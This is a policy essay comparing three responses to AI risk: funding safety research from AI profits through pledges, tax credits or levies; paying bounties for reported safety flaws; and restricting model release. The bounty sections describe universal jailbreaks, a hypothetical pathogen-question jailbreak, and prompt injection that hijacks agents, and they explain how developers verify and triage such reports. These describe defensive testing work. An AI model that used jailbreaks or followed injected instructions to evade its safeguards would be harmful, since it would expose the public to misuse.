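# Funding safety research from AI profits and paying for reports of safety flaws, compared with restricting release

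## What the two proposals are and what risk they address

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models can harm people who aren't their customers, through accidents or misuse. One response is release restriction, in which a developer or government withholds, delays or limits access to a model. Two other proposals aim to reduce the risk without forbidding any release. In the first, developers put part of their earnings into safety research, which is work to find, understand and prevent harmful behaviour or misuse of AI systems. In the second, they pay outsiders who find and report dangerous flaws in a model.

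### Why a developer spends too little on safety

All of these positions start from an externality, which here means harm that an activity causes to people other than those who profit from it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, explains the idea with a car recall. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver, who chose the car and can choose another brand next time, but they also endanger pedestrians, who had no say in the purchase. Many harms from AI likewise fall on people who didn't choose the product. For example, biased software that estimates a defendant's risk before trial harms the defendant rather than the court that bought it.

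Suppose a company expects $10 billion in profit from a new model that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that would do $500 billion of damage to outsiders. A $1 billion safety programme would halve that chance. This would be worth the money for society, because it would avoid $2.5 billion of expected damage (half a percent of $500 billion). But if everything the company owns is worth $50 billion, no court can take more than that, so the programme would save the company at most $250 million (half a percent of $50 billion). A company that cared only about profit would not spend four times what it stood to save.

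Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it lacks the assets to compensate its victims in full. The problem affects large firms as well as individuals, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which cites strong evidence from environmental liability. Even when a statute sets no limit on damages, the liable party's solvency typically limits what anyone can collect, as *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) points out.

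Even the $250 million figure is too high, because it assumes that victims always win in court. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, with responsibility shared among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. If the victims in the example recovered their money only half the time, the programme would be worth $125 million to the company.

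Even if liability worked perfectly, developers would still be likely to do too little safety research, because ideas can be copied. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private actors invest less in invention than society would prefer for this reason, and *Position* (2025), a paper calling for mandatory release of small versions of frontier models, applies his argument to AI. A developer that discovers a better way to detect deception in a model also protects the customers of every rival that adopts the method, but it cannot easily charge those rivals. This argument favours paying for research in particular, because a release rule can force a developer to make its own model safe without giving it any reason to produce knowledge that others can use.

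Companies do have commercial reasons to be careful. Customers pay more for products they believe are safe, and accidents damage a company's reputation and bring lawsuits and regulation. Askell and colleagues take these incentives seriously, and add that the people who run and staff companies care about more than profit. But they doubt the incentives are strong enough in AI, partly because customers can seldom judge how safe a complex model is. A first-mover advantage, where one exists, makes the problem worse because companies lose more with each month they spend on testing.

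Nobody has measured the size of the shortfall well. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared AI harms to those of pollution and tobacco but acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. It also noted that companies might have more reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests, because losing trust could hurt them in the long run. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) has since provided a theoretical analysis of one common arrangement, in which a single model provider serves several competing firms that build products on its model. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over an access fee. The firms then choose their own safety spending and compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, while the provider gains from a safer model only through the fees it can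 charge.

In Tsoy's model, competition generally pushes the downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may spend less than that level because it captures only part of the value its safety work creates, even though the firms would collectively gain by paying it to do more. So the provider can spend too little on safety even if harm to the public is ignored. But the model covers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic output or unqualified advice. For catastrophic risks, the argument still rests on reasoning like the $50 billion example and on analogies from other industries.

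### Where the pairing comes from

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper by more than twenty researchers led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, contains both proposals. It is about open weights, the publication of a model's learned parameters so that anyone can run and alter the model. Meta published Llama 2 this way in July 2023. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic kept GPT-4 and Claude 2 on their own servers and gave users access through an API, an interface that the developer can monitor and filter.

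Seger and colleagues accept that openness had until then done much more good than harm in software and most AI development. They argue that this may not hold for some highly capable models in the near future, partly because a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. They therefore ask what people want from openness and whether safer methods could provide it. The benefits they examine are outside evaluation of models, faster progress, and control over AI that is spread beyond a few companies.

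Safety bounties are a form of outside evaluation. Anyone with the weights can probe a model for faults. If a developer keeps the weights to itself, it needs another way to bring in outside evaluators. The paper suggests releasing the model in stages, giving auditors special access, engaging red teams (groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses), or offering rewards to the public. Unlike auditors and chosen red teams, bounty hunters need no vetting beforehand. They would work through the API, and the paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how far this limits what they can find. Used this way, a bounty accompanies the restriction on weights and makes up for some of what is lost through it.

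The profit commitment appears elsewhere, in a box on ways to speed up safety research. There the authors suggest that leading developers agree to commit a percentage of profits or research hours to safety projects. They expect such agreements to weaken the temptation to cut corners and to correct the large mismatch between what the companies spend on making models more capable and what they spend on making them safe. The box also proposes international research institutions and very large prizes for safety breakthroughs, and the authors write of all these proposals, "These are not alternatives to model sharing". A summary table in the same part of the paper lists the profit commitment among "alternative methods for driving AI progress", but the explicit statement is the better guide, because a developer that gives a tenth of its profits to safety research still has to decide whether to publish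 its weights.

Seger and colleagues do not offer either idea as a replacement for restricting release. Their first recommendation is that some models will be too risky to open-source, at least initially. Their last is that governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes are high, with licensing and fines among the options. The paper does not argue for research funding or bounties instead of limits on release, so anyone who favors that needs a further argument.

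### Money for safety and money for the public

Seger and colleagues distinguish the profit commitment from the idea that AI companies should share their wealth. They discuss sharing wealth as a part of spreading control, where the aims are to ease job losses from automation, keep the gap between AI-leading and AI-lagging countries from widening, and pay the people whose work went into training data. The means they list are state taxation and redistribution, licensed data sets that compensate creators, and the windfall clause, a binding promise, made in advance, to give away a share of profits if they become extraordinarily large.

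In the earlier example, if the company gave $1 billion to the public, many people would be better off, but the chance of the accident would stay at 1 in 100. If it spent the same sum on the safety programme, the chance would fall to 1 in 200, but people who had lost their jobs would receive nothing. A windfall clause could name safety research as its beneficiary and would then belong with the profit commitments, but readers can't tell from the label alone where the money goes.

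### Terms, and how each position would change the example

A profit commitment is a developer's voluntary promise to spend a stated share of its profits, revenue, research budget or computing power on safety research. Under a levy, a government requires developers to pay and spends the money on a stated purpose, here the same research. Tsoy mentions a similar measure, a subsidy for the provider's safety work that the regulator finances partly by taxing the companies involved. The term "safety tax" means the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one of equal capability, which is the $1 billion in the example. It is neither a profit commitment nor a levy, and no government collects it.

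Either kind of payment could get the programme done. The company will pay up to $250 million out of self-interest, so a fund that covered the other $750 million would be just enough to make it go ahead, and a prior promise of a tenth of its profits would cover the whole cost. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, with a reference split of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Taking extra computing power for safety from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, but taking it from capability research delays every later capability. A large enough commitment of the second kind slows development without any prohibition, so funding and restriction are less distinct than they sound.

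A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security vulnerabilities in software. A safety bounty extends the offer to harmful model behaviour and failed safeguards, even when no security vulnerability is involved. It most often targets jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden questions. The company must triage the reports it receives, sorting them into valid, duplicate and worthless and ranking the valid ones. Researchers who send reports may also want a safe harbour, which is a promise that the company will not sue, ban or report them for testing a system within stated rules.

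Suppose that a tenth of the accident risk in the example comes from one jailbreak that the company doesn't know about and could fix cheaply. A report of it would spare society $500 million in expected damage and the company $50 million. Even a company that cared only about its own losses would therefore pay a reward of a few hundred thousand dollars. Bounties depend less on goodwill than research funding does, but they only work for dangers that an outsider can find and the developer can fix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly classes bug bounties under the identification of risks, and release strategies under mitigation, the reduction of risks already identified.

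Release restrictions range from a developer choosing to start with a small group of users to a government requiring a licence to publish a model's weights. If a regulator barred the company from releasing its model until it had completed the safety programme, the company would spend the $1 billion rather than forgo $10 billion. A permanent ban would prevent $5 billion of expected damage but lose the $10 billion profit and the model's value to its users, which is a poor trade on these numbers. If the chance of the accident were 1 in 20, the expected damage would be $25 billion, and even half of that would exceed the profit. Much of the disagreement between the positions is about which of these cases a given model resembles, and whether anyone can tell before release.

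| Position | What it changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fund research | How much safety work gets done, and who pays for it | Developers hand over the money, it buys methods that work, and developers adopt them in time |
| Pay for flaws | Who searches for flaws, and what a finder gains by reporting one | Outsiders can find the serious flaws with the access they have, and the developer can fix them |
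| Restrict release | Who can use a model, when, and in what form | Somebody can recognise a dangerous model beforehand, the restriction holds, and the harm avoided outweighs the benefits lost |

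## The case for funding safety research out of AI profits

Supporters of this approach want to make safety work more profitable while leaving developers free to build and sell what they like. The law professor Yonathan Arbel writes in *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) that tax credits and government purchasing rules "neither impose compliance costs nor slow development". In his view, American policymakers see AI as a contest with China and are reluctant to impose mandates, so a reward for safety work can become law when a prohibition can't. In *Racing to Safety*, a law review article from the same year, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that tax incentives "can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable".

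Funding set as a share of the industry's money also grows with the industry. A government that grants $100 million a year to safety research has to vote for a larger grant each time developers double their spending if it wants to keep pace, whereas a pledge of 5 percent of that spending doubles automatically. In Gan's scenario, where a developer's computing power doubles every six months, a constant 5 percent share gives safety researchers twice as much computing power after six months. A pledge helps only if it exceeds the share developers already spend on safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety, and a pledge set at the current ratio would preserve it.

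Supporters also point out that companies don't fall behind one another if they all pay the same share. Suppose two developers each spend $12 billion a year on research. If both set aside 5 percent for safety, each has $11.4 billion left. If only one does, its rival has $600 million a year more to spend on new capabilities. Seger and colleagues therefore propose agreements among the leading developers rather than separate pledges. A developer that stays outside the agreement, perhaps in another country, would still have that spending advantage.

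Gan estimates what extra safety work might achieve during the 18 months in which, in his scenario, AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The scenario assumes a 75 percent chance that humans lose control of AI if development runs at full speed. That chance falls to 51 percent if customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that period and the developer uses the freed computing power for safety research, most heavily at the start relative to what customers use. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. These results suggest that early safety research could be very valuable, but they aren't a forecast, because they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety knowledge builds up and how much it helps, which nobody has measured.

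Arbel's claim that funding safety research doesn't slow development is harder to defend. Safety researchers need the same chips as everyone else at the company, and Gan cites a 2026 filing in which Anthropic states that demand for computing power has historically exceeded its capacity. Such a company has to take extra computing power for safety from either customers or capability research. Gan also reports that, according to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan calculates that with a share that high, cutting capability research reduces risk with less harm to customers than cutting their service directly, but it delays new capabilities. Arbel's claim holds best for small sums and for work that needs salaries more than chips.

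### Promises that developers could make

The windfall clause is the most detailed of the voluntary designs. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that developers sign before any of them has a serious prospect of enormous profits, because a promise costs little while the event that triggers it is unlikely. The paper ties the payment to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so that inflation and general growth don't trigger it. As with an income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The paper's example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

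| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on that slice | Size of the slice in the example | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10 percent of its profit. If its profits reached a tenth of world output, it would give away about 18 percent of them. (Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, a critique of the clause, puts this at 1.81 percent of profits, but that figure is the payment as a share of world output.)

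O'Keefe and colleagues put the 2019 cost of the promise at about $650 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of earning such profits, using a discount rate of roughly 10 percent a year. A rate of exactly 10 percent gives closer to $1 billion. The largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $414 million in the same dollars, so the promise would be expensive but not far out of proportion to existing corporate giving.

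That comparison matters legally because directors of American companies have to act in the company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts judge a gift by its expected cost when the directors agreed to it. They compare such a gift to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion. A salary of that size would have been wildly excessive for a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but the options were acceptable as an uncertain reward.

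The clause would provide money too late for safety research. If the world produces $100 trillion a year, a signatory owes nothing on its first $100 billion of annual profit. The company in the earlier example, which expected to earn $10 billion, would pay nothing towards its $1 billion safety programme. It would owe $1 billion only once it earned $200 billion in a year, long after it had released the model the programme was for.

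The Collective Intelligence Project, which cares more about inequality, also objects to the timing. It argues that a company would owe money only after wealth had become extremely concentrated, and by then the company might be powerful enough to ignore its promise. It also thinks governments would probably break up or nationalise such a company first. The US government broke up the telephone monopoly Bell System, whose revenue at its peak was only about 0.4 percent of world output.

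Seger and colleagues suggest committing a share of ordinary profits, which has no such threshold, but they don't name a percentage. Their alternative is a share of research hours, which a company can contribute even when it makes no profit. But hours alone may not help much if the researchers can't get the computing power to run their experiments.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They note that only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. They also argue that larger training runs won't solve problems such as overseeing a model that can produce false but convincing answers, and that some of these problems may need breakthroughs. They base the one-third figure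 on the scale of the danger, not on a costed list of projects, so it is better read as a statement of priority than as an estimate of need.

Bengio and colleagues support safety research but still see a role for restrictions. They admit that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the problems in time, and they want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if necessary.

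### Profit, revenue, research spending or computing power

The amount and timing of the funding depend on the choice of base. Over two years, a hypothetical developer trains a new model and then sells it. In the first year, it has $20 billion in revenue, spends $12 billion on research and development and $13 billion on everything else, and loses $5 billion. In the second, it has $45 billion in revenue, spends $15 billion on research and development and $20 billion on everything else, and earns the $10 billion profit from the earlier example. Computing power accounts for $16 billion of its costs in the first year and $24 billion in the second.

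| Base | 1% in the training year | 1% in the sales year | Share that would raise $1 billion in the sales year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | $0 | $100 million | 10% |
| Revenue | $200 million | $450 million | 2.2% |
| Research and development | $120 million | $150 million | 6.7% |
| Computing power | $160 million | $240 million | 4.2% |

A share of profit provides no money in the year a model is trained, when safety researchers could still change it before anyone used it. It is also a poor budget for a research team, which needs to pay its staff every year, including years without a profit. A company has some choice over when and where its profits appear, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "strategic accounting practices". If the developer belongs to a larger company, the parent might make a large profit from advertising while its AI division loses money, so the promise has to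 specify whose profit counts.

Revenue is harder to hide than profit, and a share of it brings in money from the first sale. But a share of revenue doesn't account for costs. One percent of revenue would take 4.5 percent of this developer's profit in the second year, but 45 percent of the profit of a rival with the same sales and only $1 billion in profit. Supporters who promise that charging every company the same share won't change their competitive positions need to specify whether they mean a share of revenue or of profit, because an equal share of revenue favours the company with the higher profit margin.

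Research spending is closest to the activity that creates new capabilities, and developers pay for it whether or not they make a profit. At the rate that Bengio and colleagues want, the hypothetical developer would spend $4 billion on safety in the training year and $5 billion in the next, several times the programme's $1 billion cost. The weakness is that the company classifies its own projects and can relabel some of them as safety research.

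Outsiders can measure computing power more easily. Gan cites research showing that governments could check compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring chips, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or using one. Telling a safety experiment from a capability experiment is harder. The AI Futures Project, whose worked example Gan uses, has nonetheless proposed that minimum shares of computing power go to serving customers and to safety research that outsiders can see.

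A share pledged to safety research can also fail to grow with the industry if the developer defines it as a share of a fixed amount. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of what it had at the start would be only 1.25 percent of what it had after four years.

### Tax credits

A government can encourage safety research by refunding part of its cost through a tax credit. In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation set out to persuade Republicans to include one in that year's budget reconciliation package, as Axios reported in *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a credit worth 25 percent of what a company spends on qualifying research. To claim it, the company would have to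 spend more on such research than it did the year before and publish the findings, with redactions for security. It would also have to maintain a public responsible scaling policy, which sets out how it assesses its models' risks and what protections it applies. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

The requirement to publish directly addresses the problem Arrow described, because the public helps pay for knowledge that every developer can then use. The definition of qualifying research is looser. Its eight areas include alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in line with human values, and protection against attacks. They also include data privacy, fairness and human-AI collaboration, and companies may already do some of that work because customers want it.

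In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of the plan, Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion in income and $40 million in qualifying research spending. Haykel says the company would pay no tax on $10 million of its income, equal to a quarter of that spending. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, this would save it $2.1 million. A tax credit would instead cut its tax bill by the full $10 million. The group calls its proposal a credit throughout, so it probably means the larger saving.

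Because spending must rise every year, a small difference in the previous year's spending can decide whether a developer receives the full amount or nothing. Haykel applies the 25 percent to the whole $40 million without subtracting the previous year's spending. The developer would therefore receive $10 million if it had spent $39 million last year, but nothing if it had spent $41 million. A company that paid for one large project might fail to exceed that spending the following year, so it would have a reason to spread the work out even if the danger was urgent.

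The general American research credit has a smoother design because it rewards only spending above a historical benchmark. *Bad Breaks*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, puts the rate at 11.1 to 15.8 percent of that excess. It also cites earlier studies in which each dollar of credit led to more than a dollar of additional research. This is encouraging for a safety credit, but those studies covered research in general, much of which companies hope to sell. Companies may respond less to a credit for safety work that mainly benefits others.

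The company would gain at most $250 million from the $1 billion programme in the earlier example. A 25 percent credit would lower the cost to $750 million, so the company would still refuse. It would need a credit of at least 75 percent. In general, a 25 percent credit changes the decision only for projects that return between 75 cents and a dollar to the company for every dollar it spends. The projects with the widest gap between private and public benefit stay unfunded. The money also does not come out of AI profits in the sense that most supporters intend, because other taxpayers cover the quarter that the company no longer pays.

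A company that makes a loss usually owes no income tax, so an ordinary tax credit doesn't help it that year. Haykel suggests that the government could pay the credit in cash or let the company sell it to a firm that owes tax.

Arbel thinks a modest tax credit could have a large effect because developers aren't short of money. He cites the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. He argues that the companies were already rich, and the credit changed where they put the next dollar. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the following decades. He expects a safety credit to influence a research director who is deciding where to assign the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

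The precedent has two weaknesses. The Orphan Drug Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the credit can't be solely responsible for the new drugs. And a regulator decides whether a drug works before the company can sell it, while nobody performs that role for safety research. Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety work from capability work the most serious objection to his plan, and he cites studies in which scores on safety tests largely track how capable a model is. He replies that companies have little reason to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy, but a company could simply relabel work it was going to do anyway. The audits that he and Eyal-Cohen propose would need to catch this, which would require auditors who understand the research.

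Companies that already value safety are also likely to claim more of the money. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen (2023) found that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful.

Arbel would also give a credit to buyers. A business that chose a certified AI service might get a tax reduction of 10 percent on each token, the small unit of text by which AI companies often charge. The credit would give foreign developers a reason to seek certification too, just as American energy-efficiency incentives led Korean appliance makers and Japanese car companies to redesign products. It would help a loss-making developer straight away by bringing it customers. But the certifier would have a harder job, because it would have to judge whether a product is safe and not just whether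 a company spent money on research.

### Penalties and levies

An earlier draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's article combined these rewards with penalties. The tax scholar Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, describes surcharges on companies that create preventable risks, for example by deploying a system that foreseeably damages critical infrastructure. Companies would also have to return earlier tax benefits if their systems failed badly. The government would spend the proceeds on independent safety research and better tests. The published article's abstract mentions only that unsafe developers would have to return tax benefits.

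Penalties may deter carelessness, but they are an unsuitable way to finance research that has to come before an accident, because the money arrives after something has gone wrong. If every company complied, the research fund would be empty. If the government could take back only its own credits, a developer that had received $10 million a year for five years would owe $50 million after an accident that did $500 billion of damage. Narotzki adds that tax officials may be unable to judge claims about AI safety and that companies could move to countries with weaker rules.

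A levy raises money from the start. Sammet and Wale designed one for a hackathon on ways to slow progress towards AI with general, human-like abilities. The charge depends on the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the bytes of training data. For illustration, they set the rate so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of data would owe $1 billion. At that rate, a medical image classifier with a million parameters and 10 gigabytes of data would owe little more than a dollar, so the levy would barely affect small, specialised systems.

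They suggest spending the proceeds on safety research or a basic income, among other things. But by their own figures, the $1 billion levy was 200 times the cost of the training run, which was about $5 million. Few developers would pay that, so the levy would fund little research. At a thousandth of the rate, a developer would owe $1 million for the same model, a fifth of its training cost, and might well pay that and carry on.

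Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, find the same conflict in every tax that singles out AI. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI eliminates its own revenue, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. A tax on computing power discourages training and raises less as training becomes more efficient. A tax on tokens applies equally to productive and wasteful uses. A tax on windfall profits leaves investment intact, but they are hard to capture and the revenue may be years away.

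The conflict is less serious if the goal is to pay for safety research than if it is to slow AI down. A low tax rate on a wide base would fund the research. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, should fund safety research. Such a tax would also raise money from developers in years when they make a loss.

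One reader of Sammet and Wale's proposal rejected their comparison with a carbon tax. A thousand drivers do roughly a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense to charge them all at the same rate. The reader argued that in AI, the first company to train a more powerful model creates most of the new risk, so charging the companies that later match it achieves little. With perhaps five or twenty companies near the frontier, an international body could require permits instead. This is a good argument against a levy meant to deter companies, but not against one meant to raise money, because a latecomer's payment buys as much research as the leader's. A second reader worried that a developer could avoid the charge by training its model on a server in a country that doesn't collect it, which would be a problem for either kind of levy.

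Public money might also replace companies' own safety research. Seger and colleagues warn that a large international safety research project could discourage the leading developers from doing their own. A levy could guard against this by letting companies deduct what they spend on safety research, although the government would then have to decide which projects count.

### Plans to share the wealth from AI

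Many proposals to tax AI companies have nothing to do with preventing accidents or misuse. Gordon and Patel describe Senator Ron Wyden's plan for a new excise tax, alongside limits on tax benefits for data centres, "to help the communities and workers most impacted" by their construction. They write that many people who want to tax AI want to help workers who lose their jobs to it. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* proposes raising significant revenue through a tax that AI companies would pay in newly issued shares.

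The Collective Intelligence Project prefers to spread opportunity before wealth accumulates. Its six policy directions include wider ownership of AI companies, shared computing resources, internet access for poorer regions and tools that make workers more capable, but none is safety research. The windfall clause would serve humanity broadly, with particular attention to the downsides of AI. Safety research could fit that description, but O'Keefe and colleagues instead describe job retraining, payment for activities such as community service, and financial support for people who lose their jobs. These measures may be worthwhile, but they don't make accidents less likely.

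Safety funders could borrow the idea of a tax paid in shares. Shares have value before a company makes a profit, so a research fund would receive something of value even in the hypothetical developer's loss-making year. New shares equal to 1 percent of a company worth $50 billion would be worth about $500 million, five times what 1 percent of that developer's profit would raise in its better year. But the fund would then own part of the company whose products its researchers were supposed to criticise.

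### Whether payment becomes permission

People often worry that taxing a dangerous activity legitimises it. A developer that has paid its levy could claim that society has put a price on the risk and accepted it.

Funding safety research gives a company permission to release a model only if the law makes the payment a condition of that permission. Governments, for example, tax cigarettes and also forbid shops to sell them to children. Bengio and colleagues ask for both research budgets and powers to halt development in the same paper. Arbel, who favours rewards partly because stricter rules can't currently pass, expects the research to make later rules easier to write. Once researchers have established good practice, courts can use it as the standard of reasonable care, which makes developers that ignore it easier to sue.

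A law that excused companies from safety testing because they had paid into a research fund would deserve the criticism. The money might take years to produce a usable method, and the untested model would be on sale in the meantime. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a different bargain, in which a windfall clause could excuse a company from part of its promise if the combined burden of the clause and taxes grew too heavy. That is fairly harmless, since it exchanges one payment for another.

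A levy can also give the people it funds a financial interest in the industry's growth. Suppose the hypothetical developer pays 1 percent of its revenue to a public safety institute. If a regulator blocked the new model and revenue stayed at $20 billion, the institute would receive $200 million instead of $450 million, so its staff would have a financial reason to hope for approval. With a levy on research spending, the institute would have at most $30 million at stake, even if the developer's research budget stayed at the first year's level. A fixed minimum payment would reduce this conflict of interest further, but it would also give up some of the growth in funding that made a share attractive.

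## The case for paying outsiders to report safety flaws

A developer that offers a safety bounty pays only when someone demonstrates a flaw, whereas a research fund pays for work before anyone knows what it will produce. The people searching for flaws also don't have to work for the developer.

Suppose a new model has a universal jailbreak that any one skilled tester has a 1 in 500 chance of finding. The developer's team of 20 would have a 4 percent chance of finding it, and 1,000 outsiders would have an 86 percent chance. These figures assume that the testers try different things. If the outsiders all copied the same tricks from the internet, the last 900 would add almost nothing, so variety matters as much as numbers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, argues that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly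 once people use a system in settings its makers never considered. Outsiders bring expertise and methods that the developer may lack.

The developer pays only if someone finds the jailbreak. If it offers $50,000 to the first person who does, it would expect to pay about $43,000. Testers bear the cost of failed searches. If 1,000 of them took part, each would earn $43 on average, and few people would give up a week's wages for that. A bounty of this size suits testers who already have a promising technique, can automate their attempts or enjoy the challenge.

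Bounties also produce evidence from outsiders, who earn money only by showing that a model's safeguards fail, whereas the developer's own staff work for a company that wants to sell the model. If many people have tried for a reward and nobody has claimed it, that is good evidence that the model has no easy jailbreaks but very weak evidence that it has no obscure ones. In the example, all 1,000 testers would miss the jailbreak only 14 percent of the time, but if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, they would all miss it 99 percent of the time.

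### Scope and access

Suppose a microbiologist finds a way of phrasing requests that makes a chatbot answer questions about dangerous pathogens. The developer will pay her only if its programme's scope, the list of flaws it pays for, covers her discovery. When OpenAI (2026) opened its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, it asked for reports in three areas. The first is agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web. Attackers can hijack agents through prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. The other two are leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks like hers, so it would not pay her through this programme.

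Google's bounty team explained a similar exclusion in its 2024 review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. Staff struggle to tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates, which matters when only the first reporter is rewarded. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible.

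The microbiologist's jailbreak matters even if it affects only the user's own session, because a pathogen would harm people who had never opened the chatbot. Dismissing flaws confined to the user's own session makes sense in conventional security, where the usual victim is another user. The number of reports is a more serious objection, since a developer that paid for every prompt that makes a model swear would soon be paying for thousands of trivial ones.

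OpenAI and Anthropic get round this in separate, private programmes, where they pay for universal jailbreaks that work on a fixed set of questions about biology. The narrow scope makes reports easy to compare, but a tester who finds an equally dangerous flaw in another field may find no programme that pays for it. OpenAI's public programme may reward other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI can take definite steps to fix them.

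The developer also has to decide who may test the model. Seger and colleagues liked bounties partly because testers need no vetting, but developers do vet testers for biology bounties. For its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI invited a list of trusted specialists and reviewed applications from others. It has good reason to vet testers, since a successful one gets detailed answers about biological threats. But vetting reduces the number of testers. In the earlier example, cutting that number from 1,000 to 50 would lower the chance of finding the jailbreak from 86 to 10 percent, unless the 50 were much better than average.

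Testers also need a suitable version of the model. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted applicants get free access to a copy that matches the company's most advanced public model, including its safeguards. In earlier rounds, the company had outsiders attack safeguards it had not yet deployed. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025. Testing before release lets a developer fix a flaw before anyone can exploit it, while testing afterwards covers the product people use and can continue as attackers learn new techniques. Anthropic now mostly tests after release, with occasional rounds on safeguards it hopes to launch.

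### Proof and triage

The microbiologist next has to prove that her jailbreak works, which is difficult because language models respond partly at random. Google's team explained that when its staff can't reproduce a failure, they don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens about once in a hundred attempts. They would need roughly 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that rare.

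OpenAI requires a reported agent hijack to work at least half the time. This gives testers a clear target and saves engineers from chasing flukes. But an attack that works one time in ten would still succeed against about 1,000 people if someone sent it to 10,000. A developer should also specify the number of attempts, because an attack that works half the time on average will succeed fewer than five times in 38 percent of ten-attempt tests.

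For the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, OpenAI wanted a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of its questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. This test leaves little room for dispute, although OpenAI could also pay smaller sums for partial success. Anthropic scores answers on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for detail and accuracy. A scale gives proper weight to a jailbreak that gets three of five questions answered, which could still help an attacker, but it relies more on the judgement of the company's staff.

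Companies have to triage the reports they receive. OpenAI's safety and security teams do this together for its public programme, and can transfer reports between the safety and security programmes. Duplicates make triage harder. In its separate bounty for conventional security flaws, Anthropic rewards only the first reproducible report and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That rule is hard to apply to jailbreaks, because two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness, and staff may not be able to identify it. Anthropic also closes false or purely theoretical reports written by AI. Bounty platforms have begun checking identities and closing obvious duplicates automatically, as Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*.

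Developers still need to rank valid reports, but Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that they had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. The company drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and expects it to help developers triage new findings. The scale considers how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that gain is, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it (Quartz, 2026).

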